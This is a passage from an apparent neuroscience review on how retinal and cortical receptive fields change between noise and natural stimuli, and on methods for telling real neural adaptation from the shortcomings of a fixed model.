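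The derivation ignores noise that enters before the filter, such as the random arrival of photons. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses this noise to explain why the centre should also grow. Suppose photon noise has a power of 0.5 at every frequency. The natural scenes above have powers of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, so at the highest frequency the noise is twice as strong as the signal. Doubling the sensitivity there would mostly amplify noise, so it is better to discard the finest detail, which a larger centre does by averaging over it. The white-noise stimulus has a power of 1 at every frequency, twice that of the photon noise, so its fine detail is still worth keeping.

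At high frequencies, then, the two arguments conflict. Equalizing the filtered amplitudes requires more sensitivity to fine detail in natural scenes, while suppressing photon noise requires less. Which effect should dominate depends on how noisy the cell's input is, which is hard to measure.

### Changes at low frequencies in the visual cortex

Sharpee and colleagues tested the equation on 40 simple cells in V1 of anaesthetized cats. They filmed natural scenes in a wood with a hand-held camera and generated noise with the same mean luminance and contrast. They alternated films and noise sequences, each about nine minutes long. They estimated both filters with maximally informative dimensions because the films were not Gaussian.

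The filters looked alike, but the difference between them was statistically significant in every cell, mainly at low spatial frequencies. For patterns that stay constant over time, the films had more power than the noise at these frequencies, and the cells were less sensitive to them during the films. For patterns that flicker at 10 hertz, the noise had more power at nearly all spatial frequencies, and the cells were more sensitive during the films.

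This reversal is fairly strong evidence that the power spectrum matters. If films only gave blurrier filter estimates, the effect should not change direction with the flicker rate. Shrinkage from regularization is also an unlikely explanation, because it lowers the measured sensitivity to frequencies with little power, and here that sensitivity rose.

Sensitivity did not change at middle and high spatial frequencies, although the equation requires a change wherever the two spectra differ. The clearest departures from the equation were at middle frequencies. Sharpee and colleagues suggest that some other factor limits the frequencies at which cells can adapt, but their data don't show what it is.

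As Sharpee, Miller and Stryker also found, the corrected spike-triggered average exaggerated the difference, here in all 40 cells. A difference remained with the better estimator, but Sharpee and colleagues leave open whether the cells adapted to the power spectrum, to higher-order structure or to both. The noise was white only on average, because they restricted each frame to one of eight frequency bands to make the cells fire more. It therefore had higher-order structure too, though of a different kind from that of the natural stimuli.

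### The information carried by each filter

Sharpee and colleagues also measured how much information each filter's output carried about the cell's spikes, using data held out from fitting. They tested both filters on both the noise and the films. For each stimulus set, the filter measured with that set carried more information than the other filter. They conclude that the cells would transmit less information if their filters did not change.

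Part of this result follows from the method, which chooses the most informative filter for each stimulus set. If the film and noise filters differ for any reason, each should do better on its own set. Sharpee and colleagues simulated a cell with one unchanging filter and found no such effect, so estimation error is not the cause. But a cell with several unchanging filters could still show the effect, because its best single filter can depend on the stimulus set.

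Comparing the two matched pairs is a better test of the equation. If the filtered stimulus keeps the same distribution and f keeps its shape, each spike must carry the same amount of information in both sets. The average values did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), and the curves had similar shapes. This agrees with the prediction, although a modest difference could go undetected with 40 cells.

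The best single filter captured only about 35% of the information that a spike carried about the stimulus. The rest must depend on other aspects of the stimulus, even though simple cells are the V1 cells that a one-filter model fits best. The cells could still be following a fixed but complicated rule, so Sharpee and colleagues also tracked the information over time and found that it changed gradually during exposure.

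### Separating correlations from contrast

Films and noise with the same contrast on the screen can differ in contrast after filtering, as in the earlier example of a cell that passes only fine detail. In *Adaptation to Stimulus Contrast and Correlations during Natural Visual Stimulation*, Lesica, Jin and colleagues (2007) call the contrast after filtering "effective contrast" and define it as the standard deviation of the filtered stimulus, with each filter scaled to the same overall size.

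Neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus are most sensitive to low spatial frequencies, so films have a higher effective contrast for them than noise does.

Lesica and colleagues recorded from these neurons in anaesthetized cats. The films came from a camera on the head of a cat that roamed through grassland and forest. They showed films at contrasts of 0.40 and 0.15 and white noise at 0.55 and 0.20. To study correlations, they compared the two low-contrast stimuli, which produced similar firing rates. The average changes were:

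| Property | Films: high to low contrast | Noise: high to low contrast | Low contrast: films to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the centre | No significant change | No significant change | −20% |
| Strength of the surround relative to the centre | −17% | −18% | −34% |
| Duration of the centre's response | +16% | +15% | +15% |
| Gain | +89% | +148% | +296% |

Replacing the noise stimulus with films made the receptive field's centre about 25% wider and its surround about 50% stronger, and cut the gain to about a quarter. Efficient coding predicts the wider centre and stronger surround when the input has natural correlations and some noise.

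The last column mixes the effects of correlations and effective contrast. To separate them, Lesica and colleagues compared two sets of stimuli whose effective contrasts were similar, the low-contrast films and the high-contrast noise. The differences in centre width, surround strength and gain were still significant.

The table's averages give a rough estimate of the differences that remain when effective contrast is matched. The gain rises almost fourfold from low-contrast films to low-contrast noise, then falls by a factor of about 2.5 when the contrast of the noise is raised. It is therefore still about 1.6 times as high for noise as for films. By the same calculation, the surround is about 20% weaker in noise, but the duration of the response is the same. Effective contrast could therefore explain all of the change in duration and much of the change in gain, but not the change in the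 width of the centre.

The reliability of the responses, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, varied with effective contrast. It was similar for the low-contrast films and the high-contrast noise, even though the cells had different filters for the two. Lesica and colleagues interpret the filter changes as a way of preserving reliability and sparseness (how much a cell concentrates its firing into a few moments). But lowering the contrast of the films still cut reliability by 54%, so it was only partly preserved.

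They estimated the filters by least squares, which can give biased results for films. To check for this, they simulated a cell with a known filter and found no significant difference between the filters estimated from films and from Gaussian noise. Bias is therefore unlikely to explain a difference in the measured filters if the cell has one filter, but the simulation did not test whether a fixed cell that combines several pathways could produce such a difference.

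An earlier experiment supports the idea that the retina can adapt to correlations. In 2005, Hosoya, Baccus and Meister exposed ganglion cells of salamanders and rabbits to artificial patterns, including flicker with correlations over time, checkerboards with negatively correlated regions, and gratings of one orientation. Lesica and colleagues report that the cells adapted to the predictable patterns, which made new patterns easier to detect. These stimuli lacked most of the other properties of natural scenes, so adaptation to correlations does not require objects or natural edges. However, this doesn't establish that the same process changes the filters during films.

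### Using one set's filter to predict responses to the other

If a cell's spatial filter were fixed and each stimulus set were enough to measure it, a filter estimated from noise should predict responses to films as well as one estimated from films. Vystrčilová and colleagues tested this on 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas, using white noise and a film with simulated eye movements.

Their model represents the spatial filter as a Gaussian centre minus a Gaussian surround, each with its own time course. They fitted it separately to each stimulus. Then they kept the spatial filter from one stimulus, refitted the time courses and the curve f to the other stimulus, and tested the predictions on held-out data. Refitting prevents a change in gain or speed from looking like a change in spatial shape.

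The cells included midget cells, which have small receptive fields, and parasol cells, which have larger ones. The fourth group, large OFF cells, was a mixture of types. The table shows how much the correlation between predicted and measured firing rates fell when the spatial filter came from the other stimulus.

| Cell group | Number of cells | Loss on noise, using the film filter | Loss on films, using the noise filter |
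|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 51 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 69 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Large OFF | 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| ON parasol | 36 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In every group, each filter did worse on the other type of stimulus, but in the three OFF groups the film filter did much worse on noise than the noise filter did on films. Vystrčilová and colleagues consider an alternative explanation for this asymmetry. Films have little power at high spatial frequencies, so they may not constrain the filter's fine detail. The film filter would then be a poor estimate, and its errors would show up when it was tested on noise.

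They answer that if noise gave the more accurate filters, those filters should include the surround, a well-established feature of ganglion cells. Its near absence suggests to them that noise does not engage the surround. They also argue that a filter can predict responses to films well even if it has the wrong sensitivity to fine detail, because a few low-frequency components account for most of these responses. The small losses on films therefore don't mean the filters were nearly the same.

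The first answer shows that the noise filter describes the cell incompletely, but not that the cell adapted. A surround with a threshold could be inactive in noise and active in films without changing. For example, if the surround averages 100 independent noise pixels, each with a contrast of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.05 and might never reach the threshold. In a film, a large bright area can change all 100 pixels together, which can move the average past the threshold.

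Vystrčilová and colleagues did not have data from a third stimulus shown in both conditions, which they say would have been the ideal way to separate a change in the cell from a difference in how well each stimulus reveals the filter. They also showed the noise before the film, so the design does not rule out slow drift in the preparation. The film was also 25% dimmer, but they argue that this cannot explain the stronger surrounds, because dimmer light usually weakens the surround.

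### Stronger surrounds with little whitening

With the film, all four groups had stronger surrounds, but only the OFF midget cells had significantly larger centres. Efficient coding predicts both changes. Vystrčilová and colleagues suggest that the centres of the other cells may already be large enough to remove noisy fine detail. Repeating the analysis with a more flexible spatial filter gave similar results, except that the centres of the large OFF cells shrank, which they attribute to the poor quality of the data from that group.

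To test whether the stronger surrounds removed correlations, they applied the measured filters to the film and calculated the power spectrum of the output. They compared it with a flat spectrum at the frequency where the filters whitened the film most.

For ON parasol cells, the filter measured with noise removed 3% of the difference between the film's spectrum and a flat one, and the filter measured with the film removed 10%. (The paper's discussion gives 5% and 13%.) Synthetic filters with centres of the same size, designed to whiten the film, removed 88%. In the other three groups, whitening was negligible even with the stronger surrounds.

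A surround can grow considerably without whitening much. If its total weight triples from 5% to 15% of the centre's, the filter's sensitivity to uniform light falls only from 0.95 to 0.85. In the four-frequency example above, whitening requires the filter to be one eighth as sensitive at the lowest frequency as at the highest, so the surround would have to cancel nearly all of the centre's response to coarse patterns.

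The ON parasol cells' filter measured with noise also whitened the film more than the other groups' filters measured with film did. Cell type therefore affected whitening more than the stimulus used to measure the filter. This could still fit efficient coding over a longer timescale, if evolution or development had matched ON parasol cells to natural scenes. But it gives little support to the idea that cells become efficient by adapting their surrounds from one stimulus set to the next.

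These results show that a stronger surround alone is not enough to infer whitening. The retina as a whole may still whiten, because the calculation of the filtered spectrum leaves out the curve f, and other researchers have proposed that the nonlinear step at the retina's output and small eye movements also remove correlations.

### More filters with natural scenes

In the cortex, natural scenes can change the number of filters as well as their shape. In *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells*, Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed anaesthetized cats natural photographs and Gaussian white noise with the same overall contrast, about 0.3. They alternated blocks of 12,000 images, each followed by a blank screen. Their model passes each filter's output through its own curve, adds the results and converts the sum to a firing rate.

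Natural scenes gave more filters than noise in 78% of the cells, and fewer in 8%. One cell had three filters with natural scenes and one with noise. In 90% of the cells, the filters from noise were weighted sums of those from natural scenes, within measurement error, so noise usually revealed part of what natural scenes revealed.

Natural scenes also produced 78% more spikes, which might make additional filters easier to detect. But of the cells that had more filters with natural scenes, 83% still did after Almasi and colleagues matched the spike counts.

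Another possible explanation is that the noise did not drive the additional filters strongly enough. The output of one typical filter covered a range of 5.9 for natural scenes and 1.7 for noise, because edges and contours in photographs sometimes match a filter closely. Even if the cell itself did not change between stimuli, a filter might have a clear effect only at the large outputs that natural scenes produce.

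To test this, Almasi and colleagues compared the curves only over the range of filter outputs that occurred in noise. If the cell were fixed, the additional filters should have equally little effect over this range with both stimulus sets. But in every cell that had fewer filters with noise, the additional filters affected firing during natural scenes and not during noise. For the filters found with both sets, 52 of 53 cells responded more strongly to the same filter output in noise, as expected if higher contrast in natural scenes lowers the gain.

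These results are evidence against the kind of fixed cell in their model, but they don't rule out other kinds. The model adds the effects of its filters without divisive normalization, and a fixed cell with it could have different curves in the two stimulus sets. Almasi and colleagues acknowledge that suppression from outside the main receptive field might contribute. An earlier summary of the work, *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells in primary visual cortex* (Almasi, Meffin and colleagues, 2020), reports that controlling for the range of filter outputs explains the difference in the number of filters. This suggests that the range of outputs is the cause, but the range could act either by making the cell adapt or by driving a different part of a fixed nonlinear response.

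The efficient coding equation does not predict the number of filters. It describes how the amplitude of one filter's output differs between Gaussian stimulus sets, but the large outputs here come from edges and contours, which a power spectrum does not describe.

### Where the prediction is hard to test

The V1 studies differ on whether noise or natural stimuli give sensitivity to higher spatial frequencies. Sharpee and colleagues found that the spatial frequency a cell was most sensitive to was 21% higher with noise than with films. Almasi and colleagues found that filters from natural scenes were tuned to slightly higher frequencies than filters from noise, although each cell's preferences were broadly similar in the two sets.

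Later papers describe the 2006 result in opposite ways. Almasi and colleagues cite it as evidence that natural stimuli increase sensitivity to high spatial frequencies, which fits the loss of sensitivity to coarse, unchanging patterns, because that loss makes fine detail relatively more important. Vystrčilová and colleagues cite it as evidence that natural stimuli shift tuning towards low frequencies, which fits the position of the peak. Both groups relate their version to efficient coding, Almasi and colleagues through removing correlations and Vystrčilová and colleagues through suppressing noise.

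The timing of the stimuli might explain the disagreement. In the films of Sharpee and colleagues, the excess power at low spatial frequencies was confined to slow changes, and at 10 hertz the noise had more power. Almasi and colleagues flashed unrelated still images at the same rate in both sets, so their natural scenes should have had relatively more power at low spatial frequencies at every flicker rate. The equation would then predict a shift towards fine detail in their experiment but a mixture of shifts in experiments with films. The two studies also used different models and different selections of cells, so this is only a possible explanation.

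In 2014, Ramirez and colleagues recorded the synaptic input to neurons in the rat's barrel cortex while moving several whiskers in many directions. These complex stimuli gave much sharper receptive fields than moving one whisker at a time, largely because of adaptation. Natural films, by contrast, gave larger receptive field centres in the cat's thalamus and in marmoset midget cells. Complex stimuli therefore don't consistently enlarge or shrink receptive fields. Because the whisker stimuli were artificial, the result doesn't show how natural touch would affect receptive fields.

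The prediction is less successful for orientation. Sharpee and colleagues found no systematic shift in cells' preferred orientations, although one might expect them to shift away from horizontal and vertical, where natural scenes have more power. They suggest that the effects of horizontal and vertical patterns may cancel for cells with oblique preferences, but they did not test this.

Even at low spatial frequencies, where the prediction succeeds, simpler mechanisms could produce the same result. Sharpee and colleagues point out that each frequency channel feeding a cortical cell might adapt its gain to its own contrast. If each channel has a gain of 1/(1 + amplitude), then with the amplitudes of the earlier example, switching from noise to natural scenes multiplies the four gains by 0.4, 0.67, 1 and 1.33. Efficient coding requires factors of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Both sets of factors make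 the cell less sensitive to coarse patterns and more sensitive to fine ones, so we can't tell an optimal filter from ordinary gain control by the direction of the change.

The size of the change in a neuron's filter could test efficient coding. Sharpee and colleagues propose measuring filters with stimulus sets whose statistics lie between those of white noise and natural scenes. With Gaussian sets, an experimenter could make the spectrum steeper in steps without adding edges, and adjust the overall contrast to keep the effective contrast constant. If there is no input noise, efficient coding predicts a specific sensitivity at each frequency for every step. Adding a known amount of fine-grained noise to the stimulus would then test the theory's prediction about input noise, which is that the receptive field's centre should grow as the noise increases.

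## Testing whether the neuron adapted or the model was too simple

A measured filter can shift with the stimulus set, even in the direction that efficient coding predicts, without any change in the cell. Take an invented cell with two inputs, x1 and x2, and the firing rate

r = baseline + erf(x1/√2) + 0.3 x2

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so only the first input's effect on the rate saturates. The baseline is high enough to keep the rate above zero. The two inputs are independent and Gaussian, with the same standard deviation.

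With such inputs, the weight that an experimenter measures for each one is the mean slope of the rate with respect to that input. For x2 the slope is 0.3 everywhere. For x1 it is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, and averaging it over inputs with standard deviation s gives

weight of x1 = √(2/π) / √(1 + s²)

| Standard deviation of the inputs | Measured weight of x1 | Measured weight of x2 |
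|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

At low contrast the first input seems almost twice as strong as the second, and at high contrast the second seems stronger. Yet the equation has no memory and its parameters didn't change. The high-contrast weights would be the same if only the spread of x1 had increased. This is roughly what happens to a channel for coarse patterns when the stimulus changes from noise to films. An experimenter who saw that channel's weight halve might well conclude that the cell had adapted to the power spectrum.

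### Comparing whole response curves

Each weight reduces a curve to its mean slope, so the experimenter can start by plotting the full curve of the invented cell's average rate against x1. Both stimulus sets give the same S shape. At x1 = 1, for example, the rate is 0.68 above baseline in both. The high-contrast set only adds more points on the flat parts. If the cell had lowered its gain, the two curves would differ even where the sets overlap.

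*Contrast Gain Control in Auditory Cortex* fitted one filter per unit to the responses at all contrasts, then a separate S-shaped output curve for each contrast. These models had a median prediction score 38.5% higher than purely linear filters fitted to each contrast separately. For 315 units, the models could predict responses in all three contrast conditions. The paper then calculated how much the high-contrast curve had to be stretched and shifted to match each of the others. A cell with one filter and one fixed curve would need no stretching or shifting.

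However, the curves can differ even when the cell does not adapt. If the experimenter plots the invented cell's rate against (x1 + x2)/√2, a compromise between the two measured filters, the slope at zero is 0.67 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.45 when it is 3. The gain therefore appears to fall by a third. This happens because a sum near zero can come from two small inputs or from two large ones that cancel. Large inputs are more common at high contrast, and a large x1 is on the flat part of its curve.

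Matching curves are therefore good evidence that the cell's response to the plotted input did not change, but differing curves may only mean that the plot leaves out another input. This is a serious possibility in the visual cortex. In the simple cells that Sharpee and colleagues recorded, the best single filter captured only about a third of the information in the spikes.

### Following the change after a switch

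If a cell's response depends only on the last 200 milliseconds of the stimulus, its behaviour must settle within 200 milliseconds of a switch between stimulus sets. If its behaviour keeps changing for seconds or minutes while the stimulus statistics stay constant, the response must depend on a longer stretch of the past.

*Neural sensitization improves encoding fidelity in the primate retina* describes a version of this test that uses whole curves. The experimenters showed a randomly flickering spot and fitted separate curves to the high-contrast period, to the interval from 100 to 600 milliseconds after the contrast fell, and to the rest of the low-contrast period. The flicker had the same statistics in the early and late low-contrast periods, so a hidden input would have the same spread in both once the high-contrast frames had passed out of the cell's filter. With a 200-millisecond filter,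 some of those frames would still affect the first 100 milliseconds of the early period.

The slower change between filters for noise and for films is harder to follow, because Sharpee and colleagues needed about five minutes of data to estimate one filter and each film or noise sequence lasted only about nine minutes. They compared filters from the first, middle and last halves of the sequences (the middle half overlaps the other two). The noise filters moved gradually away from the film filter, but the effect was weak, and the film filters did not change noticeably.

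To improve the time resolution, they held one filter fixed and tracked how much information its output carried about the spikes, which takes only about 30 seconds of data per estimate. The fixed filter came from the second half of the films, when the cells should have been well adapted to them. If a cell adapts, its actual filter still differs from the fixed one when the films begin, so the fixed filter's output carries relatively little information about the spikes. The information rises as the actual filter approaches the fixed one, then falls during noise as the actual filter moves away again. If the cell never changes, the information should show no trend during films or noise, even if the cell follows a complicated rule that a single filter describes badly.

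Sharpee and colleagues applied this test to the 40 simple cells in their main analysis and to five more that had a reliable filter only for films. On average across these 45 cells, the information rose with a time constant of 42 seconds during films and fell with a time constant of 22 minutes during noise. Most individual cells showed no significant trend, presumably because estimates from such short periods are noisy. The test therefore shows adaptation in the population average, but not which cells adapted or how many.

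The 22-minute figure is also an extrapolation, because a process with that time constant is only about a third complete at the end of a nine-minute sequence. The estimate assumes that the change is exponential.

Natural films have long-lasting correlations, so the information might have risen only because the test data came closer in time to the data used to estimate the filter. To check this, Sharpee and colleagues estimated the filter from the middle half of the films and tested it on the first and last quarters. Closeness in time would have made the information rise in the first quarter and fall by the same amount in the last. The information rose in the first quarter, with a time constant of 55 seconds, but did not fall in the last. The mean and standard deviation of the filtered stimulus were also stable.

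The information carried by a fixed filter also depends on the cell's curve f. If a cell fires whenever its filtered stimulus exceeds one standard deviation, raising the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations increases the information per spike from 2.66 to 3.9 bits without changing the filter. A slow drift in threshold, like the one in salamander ganglion cells, could therefore produce a similar trend, but a drift of that size would also reduce the share of frames with spikes from 16% to 7%, and the average firing rates in this experiment were stable.

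The filter measured with noise should have given the opposite pattern, with information rising during noise and falling during films. Sharpee and colleagues found no significant trend during either. They suggest the cells adapted to noise so slowly that the noise filter came from cells that were only partly adapted. Their short-period estimates for this filter were also lower than the estimate from the whole recording, which suggests the short-period estimates were unreliable. These explanations are reasonable, but the evidence for adaptation still comes mainly from the film filter.

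The results are still strong evidence against a fixed cell with a short memory. Sharpee and colleagues point out that if a fixed cell's best single filter depends on the stimulus set, the difference should appear immediately after the stimulus set changes. A gradual trend requires a slower process. It is unclear how much of the difference between the film and noise filters develops gradually, and the rest could be an immediate effect of a fixed nonlinearity.

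Tracking the change over time is less useful when the filters change as quickly as those of salamander ganglion cells, because fast adaptation would look the same as a fixed rule with a 200-millisecond memory.

### Repeating one stimulus after different sets

In the invented cell, a test pulse with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 raises the rate by 0.68 whatever came before it. If a real cell's response to the same pulse depends on the preceding stimulus set, that set has changed the cell's state.

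The pulse must come after the adapting stimuli have left the time window of the cell's filter, but before the cell recovers from adaptation. Kim and Rieke could run their test with a dimming because their ganglion cells' filters were much shorter than the time the cells took to recover.

The choice of pulse also affects whether the test detects adaptation. Suppose adaptation halves the invented cell's gain for x1, so that the first term becomes erf(0.5 x1/√2). A pulse of x2 alone would not reveal the change. With a pulse of x1 = 3, the response would fall only from 1.00 to 0.87, but with x1 = 1 it would fall from 0.68 to 0.38. Identical responses to one pulse are therefore weak evidence that a cell has not adapted. A better test uses several pulses that cover different inputs and strengths, including some weak ones.

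A related approach is to change what surrounds a stimulus. *Contrast normalization affects response time-course of visual interneurons* found that, in flies, a changing pattern around a cell's receptive field altered the time course of its response, while a stationary pattern did not. The paper considered one model in which a fixed curve saturates and another in which the surround changes the cell's membrane time constant, which is how quickly its voltage follows its input. It rejected the fixed curve because the time course depended on the surround and was not simply a result of saturation.

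A change in membrane conductance could explain why gain and speed often change together. A steady current I through a membrane with conductance g changes the voltage by I/g, and the time constant is C/g, where C is the capacitance. If stimulating the surround opens enough channels to double the conductance, the response is half as large and the cell reacts twice as fast.

This experiment rules out one simple fixed model, but not fixed rules in general. The surround was present during the response, so it was part of the current stimulus. A rule could take the surround as an input, let it control the conductance, and keep the same parameters throughout.

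### Simulating a cell that does not adapt

Another test is to simulate cells with fixed parameters, as Bonin and colleagues did to check for bias. Any change in these cells' measured filters must then come from the stimuli or the analysis.

Sharpee and colleagues ran a control for their information measurements using simulated cells that fired between 80 and 13,000 spikes in the test data. With fewer spikes, the filter captured less information, but the loss was about the same for noise and natural stimuli. Differences in spike count are therefore unlikely to explain the differences in information between the two stimulus sets.

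A control with only one filter can mislead, as the invented cell at the start of this section shows. With Gaussian inputs, the simulation would give filters of the same shape at both contrasts, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the cell had adapted.

More realistic model cells can show many of the signs of adaptation even when their parameters are fixed. In 2005, Borst, Flanagin and Sompolinsky examined the standard model of motion detection in flies, which multiplies the signal from one point in the image by a delayed signal from a neighbouring point. They found that larger fluctuations in velocity lowered the model's gain and made its response faster, although its parameters stayed the same.

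The gain falls partly because the detector responds best to a particular velocity. For a steadily moving striped pattern, its response is proportional to

v / (1 + v²)

where v is the velocity divided by the best velocity. If v varies slowly with a standard deviation of 1, linear regression gives a gain of 0.34. With a standard deviation of 3, many velocities are beyond the best one, and the gain is only 0.07. Fast fluctuations have further effects, because the response then depends on how the velocity changed during the delay.

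These results offer an alternative explanation for some of the apparent adaptation in the fly's H1 neuron, but probably not all of it. Edelson and colleagues found that the range of contrasts had a lasting effect, which a motion detector with a short memory would not easily reproduce.

In 2007, Gaudry and Reinagel reported a similar result for the lateral geniculate nucleus. Neurons there partly adjust their gain to the contrast of flickering noise, and Gaudry and Reinagel's non-adapting model did too. When contrast fell, the timing of the model's spikes and the number of spikes per response became more variable, as in the recordings. How much the model's gain compensated for contrast depended on noise and on refractoriness, the brief reduction in a cell's ability to fire after each spike.

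A refractory period alone can compress a cell's responses. If a cell cannot fire for 5 milliseconds after each spike, a drive that would otherwise produce 100 spikes per second produces 67. A drive four times as strong produces 133, only twice as many.

Gaudry and Reinagel's model also showed brief changes in firing rate just after a change in contrast. They found these were enough to produce the temporary changes in information that other researchers had reported in other neurons. A temporary change after a switch in contrast therefore proves adaptation only if it lasts longer than it could in a plausible cell with fixed properties. Gaudry and Reinagel accept that the intrinsic properties of real neurons change during contrast adaptation. Their model shows only that part of the evidence for adaptation is ambiguous.

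### Fitting one model to both stimulus sets

If a cell follows a fixed rule, a complex enough model should predict its responses to both stimulus sets with the same parameters. For the invented cell, a model with two filters and a separate curve for each would be enough.

Liu and Gollisch (2015), in *Spike-Triggered Covariance Analysis Reveals Phenomenological Diversity of Contrast Adaptation in the Retina*, tested a related idea on 345 salamander ganglion cells. They alternated 100 seconds of uniform flicker at 12% contrast with 20 seconds at 32%. For each cell at each contrast, they used spike-triggered covariance to find the two most informative filters, which together captured about 80% of the information in a spike. They then asked whether weighted sums of a single pair of filters could reproduce the spike-triggered averages from both contrasts.

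In 293 cells, the high-contrast pair of filters generally reproduced both averages well, with different weights at each contrast. The low-contrast pair did not reproduce the high-contrast average, because additional filters became relevant as contrast rose. So for most cells, the measured filter changed mainly because the relative weights of existing filters changed.

A cell that does not adapt could produce this result. Both of the invented cell's measured filters are weighted sums of x1 and x2, and the weights change because one input saturates. But a cell that adapted by adjusting the gain of each pathway would also have a fixed set of filters with changing weights. Liu and Gollisch found that a model with feedback from the cell's own spikes and a model with synaptic depression (a temporary weakening of synapses after strong activity) were both broadly consistent with these cells.

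The remaining cells needed other explanations. In 24 cells, the stimuli that preceded spikes formed two clusters, one from the pathway that responds to brightening and one from the pathway that responds to darkening. The brightening pathway produced 8% of the spikes at low contrast and 20% at high contrast. Mixing two fixed filters in different proportions did not explain the change in the average stimulus before a spike, and the fit often required a negative weight for the brightening pathway. Each pathway therefore seems to adapt separately, although the brightening pathway produced too few spikes for Liu and Gollisch to test it alone.

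In the other 28 cells, spike timing depended especially strongly on the stimulus, with weaker stimuli causing later spikes. Liu and Gollisch simulated a linear-nonlinear cell without adaptation and delayed each spike by an amount that depended on the drive's strength. The simulated cell's spike-triggered average was slower at low contrast, as in the recordings, even though its filter was the same at both contrasts.

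In mouse retina, a model with fixed parameters predicted responses very accurately. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells*, recorded currents and spikes from ON-alpha cells, a type of large ganglion cell that responds to brightening, while the contrast of a flickering spot switched every 10 seconds. Their model has the form

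current = excitation × suppression factor

The suppression factor depends on a second filter, which lags behind the excitatory one by about 11 milliseconds. The factor is close to 1 when this filter's output is small and falls when the output is strongly positive or negative. At high contrast, the factor cuts each response short soon after its peak. At low contrast, it hardly changes, so the current depends almost entirely on excitation.

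With one set of parameters, this model predicted the currents at both contrasts better than linear-nonlinear models fitted separately to each contrast. When Cui and colleagues analysed the model's predicted currents as if they were recordings, the filters appeared to change gain with contrast. Across 13 cells, these apparent gain changes had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured ones. With a term for recent spikes added, the model explained more than 90% of the predictable variance in the firing rate of each of 11 cells.

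This is strong evidence that a fixed rule can account for fast contrast adaptation in these cells. It provides less evidence about slow adaptation, which was barely detectable in them. A model with such a short memory could not reproduce the half-minute drift in salamander ganglion cells.

Predicting responses at both contrasts did not identify the mechanism either. Suppression might come from inhibitory cells or from depression at the synapse, and a model of synaptic depression predicted responses to the flickering spot nearly as well. Cui and colleagues therefore presented a spot and a surrounding ring that flickered independently. With this stimulus, the depression model improved on a linear-nonlinear model by only 1.8%, compared with 8.6% for the divisive model. Excitation came mainly from the spot and suppression mainly from the ring, which is hard to explain if suppression results only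 from earlier excitation at the same synapses.

Latimer and Fairhall (2020), in *Capturing Multiple Timescales of Adaptation to Second-Order Statistics With Generalized Linear Models*, examined whether the memory could come from a cell's own spikes. In their model,

rate = exp(k·stimulus + h·recent spikes + b)

where k is the stimulus filter, h contains the weights on past spikes and b sets the baseline. These parameters do not depend on contrast. Because of the exponential, subtracting from the sum divides the rate. If a cell fires more at high contrast and the extra spikes subtract 1 from the sum, the rate for any given stimulus falls to 37% of what it would have been.

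Latimer and Fairhall fitted this model to spikes from simulated neurons with realistic sodium and potassium channels. They used inputs with four standard deviations, from 1 to 2. The simulated neurons rescaled their gain best when their maximum sodium and potassium conductances were about equal. The fitted models reproduced this pattern, but needed roughly 150 milliseconds of spike history to reproduce it across all the inputs.

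A model can reproduce the signs of adaptation without predicting the responses. Models fitted only at a stimulus standard deviation of 1 showed the right pattern of gain rescaling across neurons, but at a standard deviation of 2 they predicted spikes worse than a constant firing rate would. Models fitted at all four standard deviations predicted spikes much better, but some of them rescaled their gain when the neurons they modeled did not. A convincing test should therefore measure both whether a model's gain changes in the right direction and how well the model predicts the responses to each stimulus set.

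The same kind of model can also account for slow adaptation. When Latimer and Fairhall simulated neurons with slow currents lasting up to 6 seconds, a model with 16 seconds of spike history explained over 60% of the variance in the neurons' responses to noise of changing contrast. The model's parameters were fixed, but most physiologists would say that a model with such a long memory adapts. The neurons were all simulated, so the results show what such models can do rather than how real neurons work.

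Other models include adaptation explicitly. *Functional mechanisms shaping lateral geniculate responses to artificial and natural stimuli* (2008) presents a model with a linear receptive field and two fast adaptation processes, one for luminance and one for contrast. The model predicted most of the firing-rate responses to complex stimuli after its parameters were fitted to simple stimuli. This is a harder test than fitting both sets together, because the complex stimuli were not used to fit the parameters.

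Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024), in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation*, placed a model of photoreceptor adaptation in front of a convolutional neural network. The combined model predicted the responses of primate and rat ganglion cells better than conventional networks did when light levels changed substantially. Their 2025 *Author Correction* fixed some figures that had shown results from the wrong models.

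A large network can approximate many fixed rules over the stretch of stimulus it receives, so the conventional network's failure across light levels suggests that it lacks a suitable memory of earlier light. It might also have had too few training examples to learn the rule. The photoreceptor stage supplies both a memory and a suitable rule, so we can't determine from its success alone which of these the conventional network lacked.

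### Intervening on the suspected mechanism

If a mechanism causes the change in gain, disabling it should remove the change. Spike history is a good candidate for this test because an experimenter can stop a cell from firing and still measure its voltage.

*Contrast Adaptation in Subthreshold and Spiking Responses of Mammalian Y-Type Retinal Ganglion Cells* (2005) reports that injecting negative current reduced the number of spikes, but the gain of the voltage response below the firing threshold was still about 0.80 times as large at high contrast as at low contrast. This part of the adaptation therefore did not depend on the cell's own spikes. The experimenters attributed it to the synaptic input, and they attributed the additional change in the spiking response to the cell's spike-generating mechanism.

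A model that relied entirely on spike history could predict these cells' spikes at both contrasts and still be wrong about what causes the gain change. The intervention reveals the error because the model predicts a smaller gain change when the cell fires less.

Finding the mechanism does not necessarily show whether it adapts. Suppose silencing a group of inhibitory neurons removes the effect of contrast on a cell's gain. The cell might follow a fixed rule, dividing its drive by the group's current activity, or high contrast might have strengthened the group's connections to the cell. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could silence the group during a high-contrast stimulus, restore its activity a few seconds later at low contrast, and then present a test stimulus. If the connections had strengthened before the silencing and had not yet recovered, the cell would still respond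 less to the test stimulus than it does to the same stimulus after low contrast alone.

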